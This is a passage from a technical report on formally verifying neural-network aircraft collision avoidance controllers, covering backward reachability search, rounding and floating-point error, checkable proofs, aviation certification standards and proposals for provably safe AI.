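This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 starting sets, called partitions. For each one, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The ownship's turn rate is constant during that second, so the motion is a linear map on eight numbers, the position and velocity components of both aircraft. If $A$ is the matrix of the equations of motion, multiplying by $e^{-A}$ takes the set back one second. The partitions are polytopes, sets with flat faces like the star sets described earlier, so this step adds no error and causes no wrapping effect. The partitions themselves are slightly too large, because their flat faces must enclose a curved range of velocities. With heading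 intervals 1.5 degrees wide, this adds at most about 0.1 feet per second at the top speed.

An earlier state counts only if the network would really have given the advisory that leads from it to the collision. The program checks this by running the network on rounded states:

```
check(S, a):        S = a set of states, a = the advisory that led into S
    P = the states one second before S if the ownship followed a
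    for each advisory b that could have come before a:
        keep = cells touching P where the network for b gives advisory a
        if a cell in keep is entirely beyond 60,760 feet:
            report a collision path
        if keep contains every cell touching P:
            check(P, b)
        otherwise:
            for each cell in keep:  check(the part of P in that cell, b)
```

Suppose P touches nine cells. The program runs the network once for each cell and gets advisory a in eight of them. It drops the ninth and continues with the other eight pieces of P. A branch ends when no remaining cell gives the required advisory. If every branch from every partition ends this way, no encounter that starts out of range can lead to a near collision.

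The cells divide positions along $x$ and $y$, and the program converts each cell's centre to a distance and bearing before running the network. Cells drawn in distance and bearing would have curved edges, and the program could not cut the polytopes exactly along those edges.

The search finds collision paths for the rounded controller, so Bak and Tran take a starting point from any path it reports and replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, the program makes the cells smaller and searches again.

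### Collisions in the original system

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision path in under a minute, even with these coarse cells. Replaying the paths in the original system also produced collisions.

In one encounter, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. A calculation from the published starting state shows that they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. When the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn and repeats it for 47 seconds. The ownship turns back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran find this case especially worrying because the system caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Comparing only the total collisions with and without the system can hide such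 cases.

In another encounter, a 1,113 ft/s intruder approaches from the front left on a collision course with an ownship flying at 140 ft/s. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. The turn gradually brings the ownship onto nearly the same heading as the intruder, which catches up with it and comes within 309 feet. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that it can react earlier, but the direction of the turn was also a problem, since a weak left turn begun at the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart.

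Bak and Tran found a possible cause of a third collision, in which the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. As the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although its position has barely changed. The network then switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a near collision follows 16 seconds later.

### Proofs for part of the speed range

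Most of these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried proving safety for fast ownships only. They proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flies at any speed. The proof used 250-foot squares and speed steps of 50 feet per second, which gives 16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 3,686,400 partitions. It took about 32 minutes.

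The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. After refining the cells, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system with the ownship at 964 feet per second and vertical separation due to be lost in 75 seconds. The case is marginal, because the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when vertical separation is lost, just inside the 500-foot limit.

They also fixed both speeds at the HorizontalCAS values. The search proved all 38,400 partitions safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, although these networks are larger than those of HorizontalCAS. The search time amounts to about 2.2 processor-hours, roughly a hundredth of the 227 that the forward analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer took. The forward analysis, however, proves a stronger result about its networks, because it covers them without rounding.

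Both of Bak and Tran's proofs check for collisions only once a second. At the HorizontalCAS speeds this matters as little as it did for the forward analysis, because two aircraft that came nearer than about 460 feet would be within 500 feet at one of the checks. It matters much more for the fast ownship, where the closing speed can reach 2,400 feet per second. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so the aircraft could pass straight through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could cover continuous time by enlarging the sets, but they did not do this.

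### What the two theorems guarantee

Bak and Tran prove two theorems about the search. Under the soundness theorem, if the search finds no collision path from any partition, the rounded system is safe under the assumed motion, with collisions checked once a second. To prove this, they suppose a collision path exists and trace it backwards. Its last state lies in some partition. The state before it lies in P, and the network gives the required advisory in that state's cell, so the search keeps the cell. Repeating this step leads back to the start of the encounter, where the search would have reported the path.

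By the completeness theorem, a program that keeps refining the cells eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original. In the main case, the original system has a small ball of starting states that all receive the same advisories and all end in a near collision. The motion under those advisories is an invertible linear map, so it takes the ball to a region with nonzero volume inside the danger zone. Once the cells are small enough, a whole partition fits inside that region, and replaying its path produces a real collision. If no such ball exists, Bak and Tran rely on the limited precision of computer inputs to show that refinement must end, but this could take far too long in practice.

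Both outcomes of the completeness theorem can be true of the same network, because rounding can happen to prevent collisions that the original system still has. The search stops as soon as it proves the rounded system safe. The proof of safety at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second therefore applies only to an aircraft whose controller rounds in exactly the same way, with positions rounded to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Rounding takes little extra computation, about 2% in Jia and Rinard's tests. Bak and Tran expect it to make the controller only slightly worse, but did not measure this. Teuber and colleagues needed no rounding for their two successful VerticalCAS proofs, which also cover unlimited time.

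### How often simulation finds the same failures

Julian and colleagues simulated encounters with sensor noise, so the noise, rather than the network, might have caused a collision. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters without noise, choosing speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range. In level flight, they averaged 17.07 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, they averaged 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million.

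In 150 million simulated level encounters, the only collisions were between fast intruders and slow ownships, with no intruder slower than 928 feet per second and no ownship faster than 452. The backward search found collisions outside these ranges, with an intruder at 390 and with an ownship at 882. The paper's text describes the simulated collisions as having slow intruders and fast ownships, which contradicts its own figures. The statistics for intruder speed also contain an error, since a minimum of 927.6 and a mean of 997.8 are incompatible with the stated standard deviation of 147.5.

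In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) turned the problem into eight test cases for verification programs, each with more uncertain variables than a single simulated encounter. In the hardest case, the starting position, both speeds and the intruder's heading can vary. They believe existing tools cannot verify this case for the unrounded system, and warn that rounding may not suit controllers with more inputs.

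Their simulations also show that safety depends heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In the hardest case, about 8 level encounters per million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, and between 411 and 599 per million when it turned steadily. The paper labels these rates both as percentages and as counts per million. Read as percentages, they agree with the 2022 simulations, which found about 11 collisions per million with a straight-flying intruder.

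### Rounding combined with stored corrections

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine rounding with the safety net of Damour and colleagues. They run each network at every point of its table's grid (53,792 points for a HorizontalCAS network and 4,053,465 for a VerticalCAS network) and store the table's answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point before it looks for a stored correction. At the grid points, it always agrees with the table.

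| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table, one byte per grid point (calculated) | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table. The last row gives a fairer comparison for these two systems, because once the controller rounds every state to the table's grid and needs only the best advisory, a plain list of advisories does the same job in less memory. They estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list.

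The networks could be worthwhile for the real ACAS Xu, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion grid points per network. Running one network at every point would take about nine minutes on one core at the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network. Storage is a bigger problem, because if the networks were wrong as often as in HorizontalCAS, each would need about 4.2 million corrections, or roughly 88 MB at 21 bytes per correction.

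Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to learn only which advisory is best. This made the networks more accurate, but it discards the scores that ACAS Xu uses to allow for sensor error. The researchers also suspect that the jump in bearing at 180 degrees causes many of the HorizontalCAS errors, and they suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly there. This might prevent collisions like the one in which the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, but nobody has tested it on the ACAS Xu networks.

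## What does a complete cover certify, and what does it leave out?

A complete cover proves one statement. Let $D$ be the operating domain, $N$ the network, $C_1,\dots,C_n$ the proved cells and $P(x, N(x))$ the property at input $x$. If

$$D \subseteq C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_n \quad\text{and}\quad P(x, N(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \text{ in every } C_i$$

then $P(x, N(x))$ holds for every $x$ in $D$. No amount of testing gives this, because a test program runs finitely many inputs. But $N$ is a formula, $D$ is a box that an engineer chose, and $P$ is a condition that an engineer wrote. The aircraft runs a longer chain:

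```
sensors -> estimated positions and speeds -> distance, angles, speeds
  -> choice of network -> NETWORK -> best score -> pilot or autopilot -> motion
```

The theorem covers only the network, and it assumes exact real arithmetic. Every other link in the control system needs its own argument. The network needs a further argument because the aircraft's computer uses finite-precision arithmetic.

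### Real numbers and the aircraft's arithmetic

Most verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers. A flight computer typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. A network with one hidden unit shows how far apart the two can be:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose a controller computes $f(x) = (x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ for inputs from 0 to 1. In real arithmetic $f(x) = x$, so a verifier can correctly prove that $f(x) \ge 0.5$ whenever $x \ge 0.75$. The flight computer uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 2 apart just above $2^{24}$. It therefore rounds $x + 2^{24}$ to $2^{24}$ and gets $f(x) = 0$ for every input, so the proven property fails on the aircraft for every input from 0.75 to 1.

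Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier missed because of rounding. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ordinary trained networks are affected too, by finding inputs that contradict a complete verifier's claim of robustness.

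The constructed networks matter little for an applicant who trains a collision avoidance network in good faith, since training does not normally produce weights in the millions. The result for ordinary networks matters more, because it concerns properties that hold or fail by a hair. A standard bound limits the damage. If a unit adds up $n$ terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most

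$$\frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_i |w_i x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24} \approx 6\times10^{-8}$$

A unit with 50 inputs and a constant has $n = 51$, so its error is at most about three millionths of the sum of the absolute values. The error carries into later layers, which may amplify it. If the final error in each score is at most $e$, the difference between two scores is off by at most $2e$. The verifier should therefore require a margin above $2e$ instead of zero in every cell. This adds only a thin strip of unresolved cells along the decision boundaries.

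ANITI describes a tool called ACETONE, which turns a trained network into C code simple enough for engineers to calculate the code's longest possible running time. In its developers' tests, the code's outputs differed from those of the training software by at most about $10^{-6}$. This is good evidence for a value of $e$, but not a proof of one.

The verifier also makes rounding errors. If the true lower bound on a margin is −0.0000001 but the verifier computes +0.0000001, it accepts a cell it should have split. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this, but fast verifiers often skip that step.

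### Proofs that a second program can check

A wrong "fails" verdict is easy to catch by running the network on the counterexample, but a "holds" verdict comes with no input to test. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends the verifier Marabou so that it also writes a proof. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, and the weights serve as the proof.

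The earlier example $f = p - q$, with the property $f \le 1.5$ on $[-1, 2]$, has a very short proof of this kind. A counterexample would have to satisfy all three of these:

$$p - \tfrac{2}{3}x \le \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad -q + \tfrac{2}{3}x \le \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad p - q > 1.5$$

Adding the first two gives $p - q \le \tfrac{4}{3}$, which contradicts the third. The verifier may have searched a long time for the slope $\tfrac{2}{3}$, but a checker only has to confirm that the two lines are valid bounds and add them, using exact fractions. When the verifier splits a cell or a unit, the proof becomes a tree with one set of weights at each leaf.

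Isac and colleagues tested proof production on the ACAS Xu networks, where it succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time. Their checker was an ordinary program that could contain mistakes, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote another in Imandra, a system in which programmers can prove their programs correct. Storing the proofs is not an obstacle. If each cell's proof held one eight-byte number for each of 300 hidden units, the proofs for a cover of 34.7 million cells would take about 83 GB, and the checker could discard each one after reading it.

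Checked proofs remove the need to trust the verifier, but they cover only the real-number formula, so the margin $2e$ has to account for any difference between that formula and what the flight computer calculates. Alternatively, the controller can round its inputs to a grid, as described in the previous section, and engineers can run every grid point on the flight software.

### The code around the network

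Conventional software prepares the network's inputs. Suppose the ownship's heading is 350 degrees and the intruder's is 10. Subtracting gives −340 degrees, or −5.93 radians, which is outside the domain, so the code must convert it to 20 degrees before the network runs. Even a correct conversion can produce an angle slightly outside the domain. The 32-bit number closest to π is 3.14159274, slightly more than π, so the network can receive an angle just beyond a cell that ends at π. Extending the cover a little past each end solves this.

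The cells at −π and π describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the domain, and a cover that checks them separately does not require the network to give the same advisory in both. A verifier could compare the two ends directly, as it does when it checks robustness with two copies of a network.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the controller chooses a network. If the proof assumes that the controller rounds the time until loss of vertical separation down, but the code rounds it to the nearest value, the controller can use the wrong network in flight even though every cell is still correct. Errors in storing the previous advisory or breaking ties are also outside the theorem.

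The largest difference between the test networks and the real system is what happens after the scores come out. As described at the beginning, ACAS Xu keeps a weighted set of possible states and adds up each advisory's scores across them. A proof that the best advisory is acceptable at every single state does not transfer to the weighted sum, because an advisory that is second best in every state can have the best total. A proof about the scores themselves does transfer. Let $T_a(x)$ be the table's score for advisory $a$ and suppose a cover proves $|N_a(x) - T_a(x)| \le \delta$ everywhere. For any weights $w_i$ that sum to 1,

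$$\Big|\sum_i w_i N_a(x_i) - \sum_i w_i T_a(x_i)\Big| \le \delta$$

The network's totals and the table's totals then give the same best advisory whenever the table's best leads by more than $2\delta$. This property is more useful than agreement on advisories for a system that weighs several possible states, but it is harder to prove with a small $\delta$, particularly at distances below 5,000 feet, where the scores jump.

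A similar problem arises with several intruders. Each run of the network takes only one of them as input, so a cover for one intruder does not rule out cases where avoiding one aircraft means turning towards another.

### Inputs outside the domain

The input domain of each ACAS Xu network covers ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. The lower limit is about 68 miles per hour, so a hovering or slowly flying drone is outside the domain. The network would still return five scores for it, because a ReLU network extends its outermost linear pieces beyond the domain, and the scores would not show that the input was out of range. Software in front of the network therefore has to check the ranges and decide what to do with inputs outside them. If it replaces a speed of 60 feet per second with 100, the property holds for 100 feet per second, not for the aircraft's actual speed.

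In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its function "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining such domains as a key remaining challenge for developers who follow EASA's framework, and finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network. The domain of a collision avoidance network is easy to define because it consists of seven ranges and lists of values, but the domain of a camera that looks for runways has to describe weather, light and terrain.

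An exact domain can still be the wrong one. In the collision, the network turned a slow ownship into the path of a faster intruder. This sequence began when the intruder came within range, so no cell beyond that range could have shown it.

### Weak properties and wrong models

A network that always answers "clear of conflict" satisfies rule 7, the ban on strong turns, over the whole domain. A verifier could prove this with a single cell, but the network would be useless. Engineers can test for weak properties by running the verifier on networks they have deliberately damaged, for example by swapping left and right. A property that a damaged network satisfies is too weak to support a safety claim.

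Proofs about whole encounters have stronger properties but rely on assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders. These assumptions limit how much the proof can establish about real flights. If $A$ stands for all the assumptions together, and the proof excludes a near collision whenever $A$ holds, then

$$P(\text{near collision}) \le P(A \text{ fails})$$

Suppose a proof assumes that intruders never turn, but they do in 1% of encounters. The proof then guarantees only that the collision rate is at most 1 in 100. Simulation of the original single network estimated a rate of 1.27 in 10,000, which is 79 times lower. That estimate is not guaranteed and depends on the chosen mixture of encounters, but a proof alone would give a regulator a much higher figure.

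Relaxing the assumptions can matter a great deal, as the earlier results on sensor error, pilot delay and turning intruders showed. A closed-loop proof is therefore most valuable for ruling out faults in the logic itself, which cause collisions even when the assumptions hold. Estimates of how often people and sensors deviate from those assumptions have to come from flight data and simulation.

### How an aircraft system gets approved

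*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the usual route to certification in aviation. Regulators accept standards written by bodies such as SAE International, RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE as ways to show compliance, rather than prescribing exact practices. An applicant first analyses what happens if each function fails. The severity of the failure sets a development assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no safety effect, and the level determines how much evidence the applicant must produce. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it.

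No one can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, also becomes meaningless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A cover of the input domain is a better measure because it shows how much of the domain has a proof for a stated requirement.

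Aviation regulators already accept formal proofs for conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how applicants can use them in place of some tests and requires the method to be sound. Nothing comparable exists yet for neural networks.

Durand and colleagues would rather not use such proofs because they find formal verifiers slow and limited to small networks. They propose treating the network as a black box and estimating its probability of failure from well-chosen samples. This is reasonable for their application, camera-based landing, but their objection about size does not apply to a 300-unit network with five inputs. Their emphasis on failure probability is still relevant to that network because of the inequality above.

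### The assurance case for ACAS Xu

ANITI defines certification as the evaluation of an argument meant to convince an authority that a system meets its requirements. The French team that backed up its networks with part of the lookup table wrote such an argument in 2021. The team's assurance case has about 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems. Its claims are what the applicant wants the regulator to accept, its evidence consists of documents such as test and proof results, and its reasoning connects the two. Backings explain why the reasoning is reliable, and defeaters are circumstances in which the conclusion could be false.

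The team published three parts of the argument:

| Part | What the applicant claims | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The team captured the right requirements for the network, the fallback and the switch between them | The table is the reference, so each piece must behave like the table |
| Robustness of the network | The team identified and dealt with every situation in which the network is unreliable | Proofs over the table's boxes find the failures, and the controller answers from the table there |
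| Validation | The complete controller does its job in flight | Simulations compare it with the real table across encounter geometries |

The cover of cells supplies evidence for the middle row only. In the last row, the team considers whether it is enough to prove that the network copies the table, which authorities have already accepted. The team decided that it might not be, because nobody can trace how the network reaches its outputs, and attached a defeater stating that standardised data may not be enough to show conformity. This precaution is sensible, since a network that agrees with the table in every box can still differ from it somewhat between the corners.

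The proofs behind the middle row have expanded since 2021, when the Toulouse group fixed both speeds. By 2023 the group had also run four sets of networks on boxes in which all five inputs vary. The names in the first column are the group's own, and the last three seem to refer to training methods.

| Networks | Three inputs: time | Boxes proved | Five inputs: time | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
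| Reluplex (2017) | 5 days | 84% | over a year | – |
| Adversarial | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Corner | 32 hours | 90% | over a month | – |
| deel-lip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The deel-lip library trains networks whose outputs cannot change quickly as their inputs change, which keeps bounds tight and probably explains the short times. Checking nearly 37 million boxes in three days takes about 7 milliseconds per box, so verifying networks with five inputs is clearly feasible. But the controller needs its fallback wherever there is no proof. The best five-input result leaves 2.4 million boxes unproved, and listing their locations at 40 bytes each takes 97 MB before the table's answers are added. The 2021 networks, with fixed speeds, failed on fewer than one box in a thousand, and the group's slides do not explain the difference.

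*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) reorganises the ACAS Xu argument around patterns that other applicants could reuse. The patterns are based on the draft of a new industry standard, whose final version has still not appeared. The paper warns that parts of the argument may have to change when it does.

### What the standards and regulators accept in 2026

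EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE's committee G-34 have been writing that standard together since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) then gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

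The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on levels A and B, which apply to functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous, and that EASA will at first accept no machine learning components at those levels. A network that orders turns to avoid a collision could well fall under level A or B, and then even a flawless cover would have no approved route to certification.

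EASA's own rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. According to the article, a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its third guidance paper, which it describes as extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

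EASA is open to formal methods. It studied them with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace in a joint project called ForMuLA, which focused on stability and robustness. EASA reports that the project identified some formal methods as efficient ways to meet objectives in the agency's guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the agency is still exploring formal methods as an accepted means of compliance. No rule yet specifies which verifier an applicant should use, how to treat unresolved cells or how much rounding error to allow for.

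EASA's 2026 conference paper contains a principle that could help, although it concerns AI-based tools that companies use in their own work. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need approval if a safety activity relies on those outputs without such a check. If the principle were applied to neural network verifiers, it would favour those that write checkable proofs, because an applicant would need approval for a small checker instead of a large and constantly changing search program.

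The FAA, the American regulator, works from individual projects. In a presentation of its roadmap, it tells applicants to demonstrate assurance at the item, system and aircraft levels (FAA, 2024). It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which does. All the networks in this report are learned. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

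Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one small neural network for which the FAA has agreed on a method of compliance. The network recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, and Collins chose it because a failure would have minor consequences (level D). The evidence they list consists of the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and includes no formal proof. The case shows that the FAA will accept a neural network without a new rule, but it doesn't show how the FAA would judge a proof.

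A cover might suit the FAA better than the draft standard, ED-324, does. The agency objects that ED-324 focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished network, and a cover is evidence about the finished network. The FAA has told industry that it wants to see characteristics including the network's behaviour inside and outside its domain, its sensitivity to small input changes, how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and its expected error and confidence. Verified cells directly address behaviour and sensitivity inside the domain, but expected error and confidence are statistical, so an applicant would still need tests.

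*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates existing verification methods and reports great potential for collision avoidance but uncertainty about how to certify it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* presents an argument for a network at the highest assurance level. It uses the FAA's Overarching Properties, an approach in which the applicant argues from stated premises instead of following a fixed list of activities. A complete cover would be natural evidence for one of those premises.

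### Guarantees for large AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers seek guarantees of this kind for advanced AI by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that others can audit. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for highly capable systems, since it can only show failures someone thought to look for. In the collision avoidance proofs, the equations of motion are the world model, the 500-foot and 100-foot distances are the specification, and the verified cells with the forward or backward search are the proof.

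In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest having a powerful AI system write programs together with proofs that they meet a specification, and having a small, trusted checker accept or reject the proofs. Nobody would have to verify the large network that wrote them, just as nobody has to verify Marabou if a checker confirms its proofs. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can stay simple however capable the system becomes.

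Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbolic models, not the physical world. Ruling out the harms people fear most from advanced AI would require a detailed model of biology, infrastructure and human behaviour, as well as measurements of their current state. He considers neither realistic. Safety is also hard to specify. A near collision can be defined by an inequality in two distances, but nobody has written a comparable formula for harmful advice. There are too many possible text inputs to divide into cells, but this is a lesser difficulty because checking outputs avoids it.

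The evidence from collision avoidance supports parts of both positions. Verification can produce a checkable proof for a learned controller, and it exposed faults that millions of simulations had not made clear. But it needed a model with only two aircraft, a handful of variables and well-understood physics, and even then an intruder that turned violated the model's assumptions. By the inequality above, a proof's guarantee is only as strong as the probability that its assumptions hold. Engineers can estimate that probability for intruders from recorded flights, but no one has a method for estimating it for a general-purpose AI system acting among people who respond to it.

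The two sides therefore disagree less about proofs than about how much useful work AI systems can do through outputs that can be checked. If a language model writes a flight controller with five inputs, engineers can cover the controller's input domain with verified cells and ignore how the model produced the controller. If the same model advises a patient or negotiates a contract, its output is text whose effects depend on the reader, and a verifier has no property to check. Dalrymple and colleagues expect better world models, built with the help of AI systems, to make many more tasks checkable. No one has yet produced such a guarantee for a system that acts in an open environment.
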